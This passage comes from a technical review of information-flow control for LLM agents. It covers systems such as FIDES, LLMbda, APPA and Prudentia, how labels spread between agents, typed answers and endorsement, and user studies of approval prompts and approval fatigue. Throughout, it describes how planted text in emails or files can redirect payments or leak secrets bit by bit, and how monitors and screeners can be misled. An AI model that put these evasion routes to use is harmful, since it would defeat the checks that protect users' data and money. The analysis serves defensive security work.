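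The error can be much larger in tests built to expose it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes 140 cases in which untrusted data was present but did not influence the later action. FIDES's label tracking flagged 94 of them, while the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, flagged one. In 14 further cases, several sources covered the same topic and none should have triggered an alarm, but NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and FIDES flagged nine. FIDES's labels also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action only through the agent's choices, a kind of flow that FIDES is designed not to track.

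Reducing these refusals requires more precise tracking. The label depends on what the model received, so even a model that never obeyed planted text would meet the same refusals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the size of the labelled unit as an open problem. Conventional programs have separate variables and files to label, whereas a language model reads one stream of tokens from many sources. The paper suggests that a web agent could label each stretch of text by the site it came from. This would separate the sources in the input, but it would not show which of them influenced the output.

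Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, estimates which inputs influenced a model's output from its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one position in the text to another. They prove that a small change in an input can affect the output only if later positions attend to that input. But the strength of attention is an unreliable measure of influence, because a model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use, such as a delimiter, and only weakly to an input that determines its answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of the real influences.

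With the limit set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 44% to 66% of unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It takes a fraction of a second per call, while asking another language model to judge a single input takes about 13 seconds and 10,000 tokens. In a test on an agent with information-flow control, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attacker's call got past the integrity policy.

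But the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can choose text unlike that sample, and would look for inputs whose influence Sightline misses. Removing labels this way lets the agent complete some tasks again, but the deployer loses the guarantee that a blocked action stays blocked whatever the text contains.

### Label creep among several agents

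Labels also spread when agents pass work to each other. Suppose agent A reads payroll records and agent C needs a figure from them, but every message between A and C goes through agent B. If B stores the messages it forwards in its context, that context is labeled secret too, and the rules may block B's unrelated work. A direct link between A and C would avoid this.

Gregory and colleagues simulated this effect in November 2026. Each simulated task is a random network of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and the simulator divides the calls among the agents at random. Some calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. An agent that receives labelled data, even just to pass it on, keeps the label for the rest of the task. The measure of lost usefulness is:

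utility loss = (calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all calls)

The main experiment used five tool-calling agents, 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, and 10 million simulated runs for each arrangement of agents. The arrangements included a ring, a star with a central coordinator, a hierarchy, a full mesh in which every agent can contact every other, and five random networks. Gregory and colleagues compared these with an ideal network for each task, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3, while the mesh matched the ideal.

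Denser networks lost less utility. Density is the share of possible direct links that exist, so it is 1 for a full mesh and 0.5 for a ring of five agents. Its rank correlation with utility loss was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that every denser network lost less than every sparser one. Loss rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context limits how far a label can spread. But it creates more links to monitor, and Gregory and colleagues use the number of links to measure the burden of enforcement. A mesh of *n* agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. A random network in which each link is present 30% of the time has about 70% fewer links than a mesh and loses only a little more usefulness. Giving all the sensitive tools to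 a few agents, such as one dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss in every arrangement.

The simulation involved no language model. It counts calls made under a restrictive label, but a real policy would allow many of those calls, and a real planner might find another route when the policy refused one. A 10% rise in the measure is therefore weak evidence of how many more tasks would fail. The correlation with density is also based on only nine networks, and it follows partly from the model's assumptions, because forwarding data always contaminates the agent in between and denser networks need less forwarding. A system like multi-CaMeL, which passes data between agents in labelled variables that the planners never read, would not spread labels in this way.

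The simulation is more persuasive about the limits of rearranging agents. Even the ideal network lost usefulness in every setting tested, because an agent that needs sensitive data for its next call must still receive that data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers will also need safe ways to remove labels.

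## Relaxing the rules for selected data

Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification relabels confidential data so that more people may read it. An agent that pays the amount on an invoice needs endorsement, because a stranger wrote the invoice. An agent that sends a company's accounts to an outside auditor needs declassification. Endorsement and declassification allow tasks that the strict rules forbid, but they weaken theorems that assume labels never become less restrictive.

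### Who can trigger an exception

Declassification is robust if an attacker cannot influence whether data is released or which data is released. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the accounts to the auditor. The release is robust if the user's request alone led to the message, but not if text that an attacker planted in a supplier's email made the agent add a second recipient.

Costa and colleagues observe that FIDES provides a form of robust declassification when a developer enforces the integrity rule without the confidentiality rule. Their looser rule for emails on AgentDojo gives less protection because it can allow a message based on the call's label alone. An attacker can then choose which data to send out and where it goes, as with Bob's document.

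Robust declassification also makes confidentiality depend on integrity. If a program endorses an address that an attacker supplied, a message to that address counts as trusted, and the rule lets the program send private data there.

An attacker might also try to trigger an endorsement. In LLMbda, a model that has read untrusted text can write code containing an endorsement, but the endorsement has no effect because its result cannot be more trusted than the context in which the code runs. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already marked the attacker's text as trusted. Garby and colleagues sketch a wrapper that prevents such chains of endorsements. The wrapper adds an extra tag to every endorsed value and stops the program if it tries to endorse anything derived from a tagged value. They have not yet precisely defined the property this enforces.

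### Typed answers in FIDES

Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. The planner cannot choose its next step without learning something from the emails. In FIDES it can ask for a single yes or no:

```
read_emails(3)                                -> #emails
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?",
          #emails, output=yes/no)             -> #answer
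inspect(#answer)                              -> planner sees "yes"
query_llm("Extract the event details",
          #emails, output=event)              -> #event
set_event(#event)
```

The planner learns that someone wants a meeting and passes the details along unseen. The strict rule would still block the last call, because the "yes" came from untrusted emails. FIDES can therefore add a type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

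yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

Each label now pairs a security label with a type, and joining two labels joins each part separately. The answer above has the label ((U, L), yes/no), while a summary of the same emails has ((U, L), free text). A policy can let the agent create an event based on the answer but not on the summary. Costa and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the yes/no type limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit, and a yes or no is unlikely to work as an injection. For tasks with more possible next steps, the quarantined model can choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

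### What one bit can decide

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, which limits the number of possible outcomes but not the harm they can do. One bit can decide whether an agent schedules a lunch, or whether it pays £50,000. If the planner asks whether an invoice is due and pays when the answer is yes, an attacker can trigger the payment with one false answer.

The limit also applies only to what the planner sees. The event details reach the calendar without it, so the sender of the email can choose the date, title and participants.

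Repeated questions weaken the limit further. Ten yes/no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so an attacker who controls them can select any of 1,024 items. The same arithmetic applies to secrets. Fourteen answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN, if the attacker can observe what the agent does after each one. In general, *k* answers with *n* options each carry at most:

k × log₂ n bits, or nᵏ combinations

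This bound holds even if the planner bases each question on the previous answers, but only if something limits *k*, which the type lattice does not do. Joining yes/no with yes/no gives yes/no, so the planner's context has the same label after ten answers as after one, and a policy that checks only labels gives the same result in both cases. A developer has to count the questions separately, as Foerster and colleagues did when they capped the planner's calls in their desktop version of FIDES.

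Costa and colleagues considered typed answers unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so they left them out of their evaluation. FIDES's completion rates therefore do not show how many of the 20 data-dependent tasks typed answers would make possible again. The desktop version's planner relied on yes/no answers about a hidden screen, which is some evidence that typed answers are useful.

### Endorsement in LLMbda

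LLMbda writes each exception into the program. In one example, an agent acknowledges an email and uses the email's category as the subject of its reply. The sending tool accepts only a trusted subject and body, but the category comes from a quarantined model that has read the email. In simplified form:

```
category = quarantine("Classify this email", email)
subject  = endorse(trusted, category)
send_email(sender, subject, "Acknowledged.")
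```

The result of `endorse` takes its integrity from the label the program asks for and its confidentiality from the original value. LLMbda then joins this with the label of the context in which the code runs:

new label = context ⊔ (requested integrity, original confidentiality)

Endorsing a secret password therefore gives a trusted password that is still secret.

The endorsement theorem requires labels that split into two independent parts, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. For an observer who ignores integrity labels and can see anything not labelled secret, every LLMbda program satisfies the same noninterference property as before, however the attacker chooses the untrusted data and however often the program endorses it. Garby and colleagues proved this for any such split, so the two parts can swap roles. Relaxing confidentiality through declassification would therefore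 leave integrity intact.

The theorem guarantees that secrets keep their labels, but the labels prevent leaks only if tools check them. The sending tool in the example requires the subject and body to be trusted but allows them to be secret. If the quarantined model had copied a secret into the category, the subject would still be labeled secret after endorsement, and the tool would send it anyway. To prevent this, a deployer needs a separate rule about who may receive secrets.

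A program can also limit endorsement to values on a fixed list of *n* items, so that each endorsement gives an attacker at most log₂ n bits of choice:

```
allowed = ["general", "billing", "complaint"]
copy    = endorse(trusted, value)
if copy is in allowed: return copy
else: return value
```

The program endorses a copy of the untrusted value before checking it, because checking the original would make the context untrusted and the endorsement would then have no effect. A value that is not on the list keeps its untrusted label. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved the bound formally.

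Account numbers don't fit on a short list unless the agent pays only known recipients. With 16 saved payees, an attacker would have four bits of choice and could at worst redirect a payment to someone the user already pays. Randori, the LLMbda test agent, has no such list. It endorses whatever account a file contains, on the grounds that the user asked it to pay the bill in that file. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori used this endorsement.

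### Auditing the exceptions

Garby and colleagues object that nobody can audit the exceptions in FIDES. FIDES does not track how secrets influence the agent's choices, and its policies can let typed answers through. They argue that a reviewer looking at a particular run cannot tell whether a value passed as an intended exception or a leak. In LLMbda, the reviewer can look for exceptions by searching the program for `endorse`.

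The objection is stronger for the agent's choices than for typed answers. When a secret influences which tool FIDES calls next, no label records that influence. But a typed answer's label includes its type, and the policy must explicitly allow that type for the answer to be accepted. A log could therefore list every call that relied on the exception, although it would not show whether the answers were true.

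LLMbda's endorsements are visible, but Randori's planner writes a new program for every request, so someone would have to review each program before it ran. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a planner from endorsing too freely. The planner at least makes these decisions before it sees any untrusted data.

### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

With typed answers and endorsement, untrusted data still influences the agent. Permissive propagation is meant to remove the untrusted label from answers that do not need the untrusted data. If an agent looks up the population of New York and finds one trusted and one untrusted page, the answer is labeled untrusted under the cautious rule, even if the trusted page was enough to produce it.

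Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the untrusted page was necessary. Their software works in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer *y* using all the documents, *C*.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and keeps only the documents that this label allows, *C′*.
3. It checks whether the model would still find *y* about as likely.
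4. If so, it discards *y*, has the model write a new answer from *C′* alone, and gives that answer the less restrictive label.

The check in step 3 is:

U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ

*U* is higher when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, and λ is the loss the developer will tolerate. The search can take many model calls when there are many labels, but only one comparison when there are two levels.

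Step 4 protects the guarantee because the model that writes the new answer never receives the removed documents, so planted text in them cannot affect what it writes. If a document is wrongly marked unnecessary in step 3, the new answer may be worse, but its label is still correct.

Of the 20 agent conversations in which a better label was possible, the method found it in 17 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a larger one. It did worse on news articles, where the smaller model found the better label for about 57% of the 647 questions that allowed one. In about 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label, it had dropped an article that the original answer needed.

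The guarantee covers the text of the new answer, but the decision to release it still depends on the removed documents, because step 3 uses an answer based on all of them. If those documents are secret, someone who sees whether an answer appears may learn something about them. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label untrusted, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a degradation-of-service attack.

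If a developer knows that the next tool needs trusted input, the agent can exclude untrusted documents from the start. The search is useful when nobody yet knows how the agent will use the answer. It also lets a trusted source endorse a claim by repeating it. If a university's IT administrator confirms a command from an anonymous web page, the agent can produce the command from the administrator's message alone.

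### When a model judges what mattered

The simplest alternative is to ask the model which documents it used. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on questions about personal records spread over 14 documents. The larger model identified exactly the right set of documents 13% of the time, compared with 86% for their own method. If a system keeps the original answer but removes a document's label because the model says it did not use that document, it has no protection when the model is wrong, and planted text may cause the mistake. Relabelling a document as trusted because an injection classifier found nothing suspicious has the same problem, and Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee.

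*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's judgement with masking. Before each tool call, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the call needs. The software hides the rest from the agent and ignores the labels of the hidden parts. If the call would still break a rule, the user has to confirm it. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network trained on attention scores.

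On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%. It also avoided the delays of asking for confirmation on every call. In a separate test of accidental leaks, its choices of which calls to run without confirmation matched those of an ideal judge in all but one task.

Masking prevents hidden text from reaching the agent directly, but the screener has read that text. An attacker might use it to make the screener hide something trusted, such as a record that the user has already paid an invoice. The agent would then pay again, and the payment call could carry a trusted label. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it never picks among documents with the same label.

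Attention scores are also an imperfect guide. In a preliminary study, Zhong and colleagues used a small open model to score inputs to calls made by GPT-4o and Claude. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for irrelevant inputs were below 0.2, but so were 44% of the scores for inputs that Claude's calls depended on. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss many inputs that influenced the calls.

DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project at Columbia University, proposes measuring how strongly a piece of text influences the output instead of labeling the text trusted or untrusted. Even a perfect measurement would not determine how much influence to allow, since a weak influence can still change whether an agent makes a payment.

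### Recovery in APPA

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that get stuck after a refusal. Reading more data cannot help, because each read leaves the agent's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. When APPA blocks a call, it therefore reports which registered remedies could make the call acceptable. The agent might have to complete a missing step, get approval for that exact call, or pass data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes personal details.

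Another remedy is to read the data in a child branch. The software copies the agent's conversation and label into a temporary child, which reads the untrusted page. Before the child starts, the parent fixes the form of the result, which can include yes/no values, bounded numbers and choices from closed lists, but no free text. The software checks the child's result against the form, passes it to the parent and discards the child's conversation.

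For example, a support agent can have a child agent read a public bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. If the ticket number has six digits and there are four severities and ten components, the child can return 40 million different results, or about 25 bits. This restricted form keeps planted instructions from reaching the parent, but it does not ensure that the severity is correct. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the result untrusted unless the deployer has explicitly decided to trust values of that form.

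An agent has to branch before it reads the data, because a child inherits its parent's label. An agent that has already read an untrusted page cannot clear its context by starting a child. If its label then blocks a call, the agent needs an approval or an approved transformation. For data that arrived without a label, a registered check can establish one instead. An approval can come from a fixed rule, another model or a person. It covers one call with fixed arguments and changes no labels, so the next blocked call needs its own approval.

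APPA checks both the current label and the label a call would produce. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow this call, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

The theorems show that a call that breaks the rules on trust or recipients can run only with a recorded approval, and that nothing the model writes can forge one. Kravchenko and colleagues call this authorised and audited release, and do not claim noninterference. The guarantee depends on accurate tool descriptions and on approvers who stay within well-chosen limits.

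With GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office workflows, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies, so most of the completed work depended on recovery.

Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it omitted several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as requiring exact recipients and allowing some actions only once.

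The second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, has 24 tasks based on a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP. APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs and stopped all attacks in 720 runs. Under ordinary prompts, it completed 71 of 150 runs that involved the agent's memory, while one FIDES configuration completed all 150. That configuration did not check what passed from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. APPA's attack success rates of zero come from repeated runs of only 44 task designs, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

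### Which tasks return, and at what cost

The relaxations restore different tasks and leave different guarantees in place.

| Relaxation | Example of a task it restores | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Declassification from a trusted context | Send private accounts to an auditor the user names | Secrets are safe only while integrity holds |
| Typed answers | Act on a colleague's to-do item if it matches a listed action | Untrusted data chooses among at most nᵏ combinations of answers |
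| Explicit endorsement | Pay the account named in a file | Secrets keep their labels, but the attacker may choose the account |
| New answer without the untrusted inputs | Use a fact that a trusted page also contains | The removed inputs cannot affect the answer's text |
| Original answer, with labels removed on a model's judgement | Use an answer that the model says came from trusted pages | An estimated error rate that an attacker may be able to raise |
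| APPA's child branches | Update a database after reading a public bug report | The parent sees only values of a fixed form, which may be false |
| APPA's approval of single calls | Make one payment after reading untrusted mail | Every exception has a recorded approval |

Permissive propagation helps least with the data-dependent tasks that the strict rules exclude. If the next step appears only in a stranger's email, the agent cannot discard the email and still do the task. Typed answers and child branches let the agent do such tasks when a developer can list the possible steps.

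Relaxing the rules only partly restores an agent's ability to repair code from a public bug report. A typed answer can select a file already in the repository, but the patch is free text, and endorsing it means trusting whoever wrote the report. For the request "Do what this email asks", a program could endorse the whole email, but the integrity theorem would then no longer limit what the sender can make the agent do.

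## Human approval of blocked actions

A person can judge cases that no general rule covers. When a constrained agent proposes an action that breaks the policy, the software can show the action to the user and run it if the user agrees. If the user says "Do what this email asks", the agent can read the email, propose the actions it calls for, and wait for approval before each consequential one. In principle, approval lets the agent do every task that the policy excludes.

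Human approval also changes the guarantee, because an action that breaks the policy, which would otherwise never run, can now run if a person agrees to it. An attacker still cannot avoid the approval request, because ordinary code decides when to ask, but the protection now depends on the person's decision.

### Counting approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the Microsoft paper that introduced Prudentia, proposes two measures of how much an agent depends on its user. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task *i*, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of tool calls in that run that need a person's approval. The first measure, human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, is the total number of approvals on the tasks the agent completes:

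HITL load = sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks

The second is the task completion rate (TCR) with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

TCR@0 counts the tasks the agent finishes without help, and TCR@∞ counts those it finishes when the user approves every request. HITL load leaves out failed tasks because in most of them the agent kept trying forbidden actions without making progress, and a real user would soon have stopped it.

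Earlier studies of systems such as FIDES and CaMeL compared the constrained agent's TCR@0 with an undefended agent's TCR@∞, although many products require undefended agents to ask for approval too. The table gives both measures for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. The basic agent has to ask before every consequential action, and the other three ask only when an action would break the policy.

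| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Basic with information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

In the older comparison, FIDES scores about 12 points lower (50.1% versus 62.5%). If neither agent may ask for help, FIDES scores about 26 points higher (50.1% versus 24.3%). Adding information-flow control to the basic agent removes a third of the approvals without changing its completion rate when approvals are unlimited, because the software skips only questions about actions it can clear itself.

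If the user will answer one question per task, the basic agent's completion rate rises from 24.3% to 54.4%, and Prudentia's lead over it shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12. The basic agent needs about 0.8 approvals per completed task and Prudentia about 0.24, so neither asks often on these short tasks.

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% versus 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 versus 36.8). The difference in completion is smaller than the variation between runs. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks with 7.3 approvals, and FIDES completed 78.9% with 41.3. With the older GPT-4o, however, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8).

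On WASP, the benchmark of injections in web pages, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of the four models tested, and no attack diverted it. The basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals on average because it had to ask before every click, page visit or text entry. Attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. But WASP has only two user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting it, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written. The result shows that Prudentia can avoid unnecessary approval requests, but it provides no evidence about tasks that require approval.

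No person took part in these tests. The software counted the actions that needed approval and assumed the user would allow every legitimate one and block every one caused by an injection. This assumption matters because some attacks on *Trident* succeeded when its testers granted every request. Prudentia's designers acknowledge that frequent prompts make people careless and that an attacker might manipulate what a prompt displays, but they leave prompt design to later work.

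### One endorsement or ten approvals

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data before the planner reads it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without the user's endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent can carry out all ten items without asking again.

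The planner decides whether to request an endorsement and can skip it if no consequential action will follow. Showing text to the user does not count as consequential. In one AgentDojo run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent determined that it would only have to display the results, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement and finished with no approvals. A forged email could still have given the user a false link.

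Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list. If the user approves actions one at a time and wrongly approves the eleventh, the attacker gets that one action. If the user instead endorses the whole email without noticing the item, the agent treats everything in the email as trusted, so the attacker can use the planted text to request any number of further actions that the user never sees.

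Those actions can include sending private data to new readers, because these tests used the looser rule for messages, which requires only a trusted context. Prudentia's designers deliberately gave users no way to declassify data in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Under the looser rule, however, endorsing an email has much the same effect as declassifying data in advance.

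HITL load does not reflect this difference. It counts endorsing a long email and approving a small payment as one interruption each, so an agent can improve its score by asking broader questions. Endorsement is easier to justify for something short that the user can check in full, such as a single account number.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval of a single action can also be too broad. Dongol shows this with two versions of an agent that answers Alice's email. In each round, the agent reads an email, receives the reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. The agent also holds private data that the plan never sends.

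In the Tool Approval example, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. Alice correctly approves a harmless reply, but before the plan sends it, text planted in the email makes the model send the private data. The monitor allows that message because an approval is available, then blocks Alice's own reply because the injected message has used up the approval.

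In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments, so an injected message gets through only if it is identical to the one she approved. Dongol proves that the recipient then gets every approved reply and nothing else, for any injection that calls the sending tool, provided the model eventually stops obeying injections. The guarantee covers the content and order of messages but not the timing leak described earlier.

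The theorem treats Alice's approvals as trusted, so it does not cover approvals given by mistake. If an attacker persuades her to approve a reply that contains a password-reset code, the disclosure counts as intended.

Seeing a call's exact arguments may also tell the user little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the incidents. An approval would be safer if the software tied it to the file's contents, much as CXI authorises only the exact change that a patch makes.

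### How carefully people answer prompts

People were approving requests without much thought long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 on consent dialogs, permission screens and security warnings. People tended to accept dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and few read or understood the permissions that software requested at installation. A warning's design strongly affected how well it worked.

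Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates do not prove carelessness.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

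The testers knew they were in a test environment, so they may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The fall in refusals is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

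Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, and a survey cannot show that awareness makes people less careful.

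People also miss attacks when they review an agent's work as a whole. In the experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that an attacker had compromised, including one that ranked job applicants after reading a CV with hidden instructions. When participants saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

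Users' confidence does not reliably show whether they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people looked for errors in a record of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

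### Fewer prompts or better ones

Information-flow control might help by letting the agent ask for approval less often and by letting the software show the user where the data behind a request came from.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that asking users for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model silently allowed eight harmless actions and left ten for the user, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. But the session took only about 11 minutes, which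 may be too short for fatigue to matter.

A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the assignment was not fully random, and the agent overreached without an attacker. Even so, a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules leaves the decision to the same judgement as before.

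More evidence supports improving what the approval prompt shows. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user expects that tool, recipient and file name. Asking the user to approve the exact call would not help, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

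They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
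| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a user who rarely encounters an attack.

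Even the best of these prompts leaves an attacker good odds if the agent can keep asking. If a user wrongly approves 24.2% of unsafe requests and each mistake is independent, the chance of approving at least one of three is:

1 − (1 − 0.242)³ ≈ 56%

A limit on refused requests would reduce this risk, at the cost of ending some honest tasks early.

Writing the summary in the fourth prompt requires software that traces the file back to the invoices. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test without human reviewers. Constrained agents already track some of this information in their labels. Prudentia's designers suggest showing the labels and the data's origin in approval prompts, but they have not tested whether this improves people's decisions.

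Software can also ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this approach in ACE, which asks for one decision on an abstract plan, and in the coding agent Devin. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more closely, or they may disagree with plans more often for reasons unrelated to security. Approving a plan in advance also cannot enable a task whose steps come from a stranger's email, because the user has to decide before the agent has read the email.

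## Whether users avoid or switch off the constraints

Some people will respond to refusals and approval requests by bypassing the constraints. If enough of them do, a company that chooses a strict agent could be successfully attacked more often than one with a looser agent that its staff are content to use. There is good evidence for some kinds of avoidance and almost none for others, and most of it comes from coding agents that do not track labels.

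### Four ways round a constraint

| What the user does | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Approves every request automatically | The software still detects and can log each violation, but no longer stops any |
| Loosens the labels or the policy | The theorem still holds, but for a weaker policy. If someone marks a whole mailbox as trusted, anyone who can send mail can influence the agent's actions |
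| Pastes untrusted text into the request | The software treats the text as the user's own words, so the integrity rule allows whatever it asks for and records no violation |
| Moves the work to another tool | The constrained agent is as secure as before, but the guarantee no longer covers the work |

Automatic approval can also mean that a model approves or rejects actions in the user's place. If the model wrongly approves an action that breaks the policy, that action runs.

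### Automatic approval

The best evidence concerns automatic approval, because the companies that make coding agents can see which settings people use. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also reported that 62% of users had either used this mode or taken the much smaller step of clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

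Users seem to approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users did this in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced users do it roughly twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more. They may be supervising the whole task instead of each step. This helps them catch an agent that drifts off course, but a prompt injection that needs only one tool call may succeed before anyone notices.

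Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, mostly recruited through professional contacts and online communities. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions altogether, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

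The evidence about why users switch off constraints is weaker. OpenAI staff argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that frequent approval prompts push Codex users into Full Access mode, where the software around the agent enforces no limits. They do not report how many users switch for this reason. Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Both companies made these claims while presenting an automatic reviewer as the solution.

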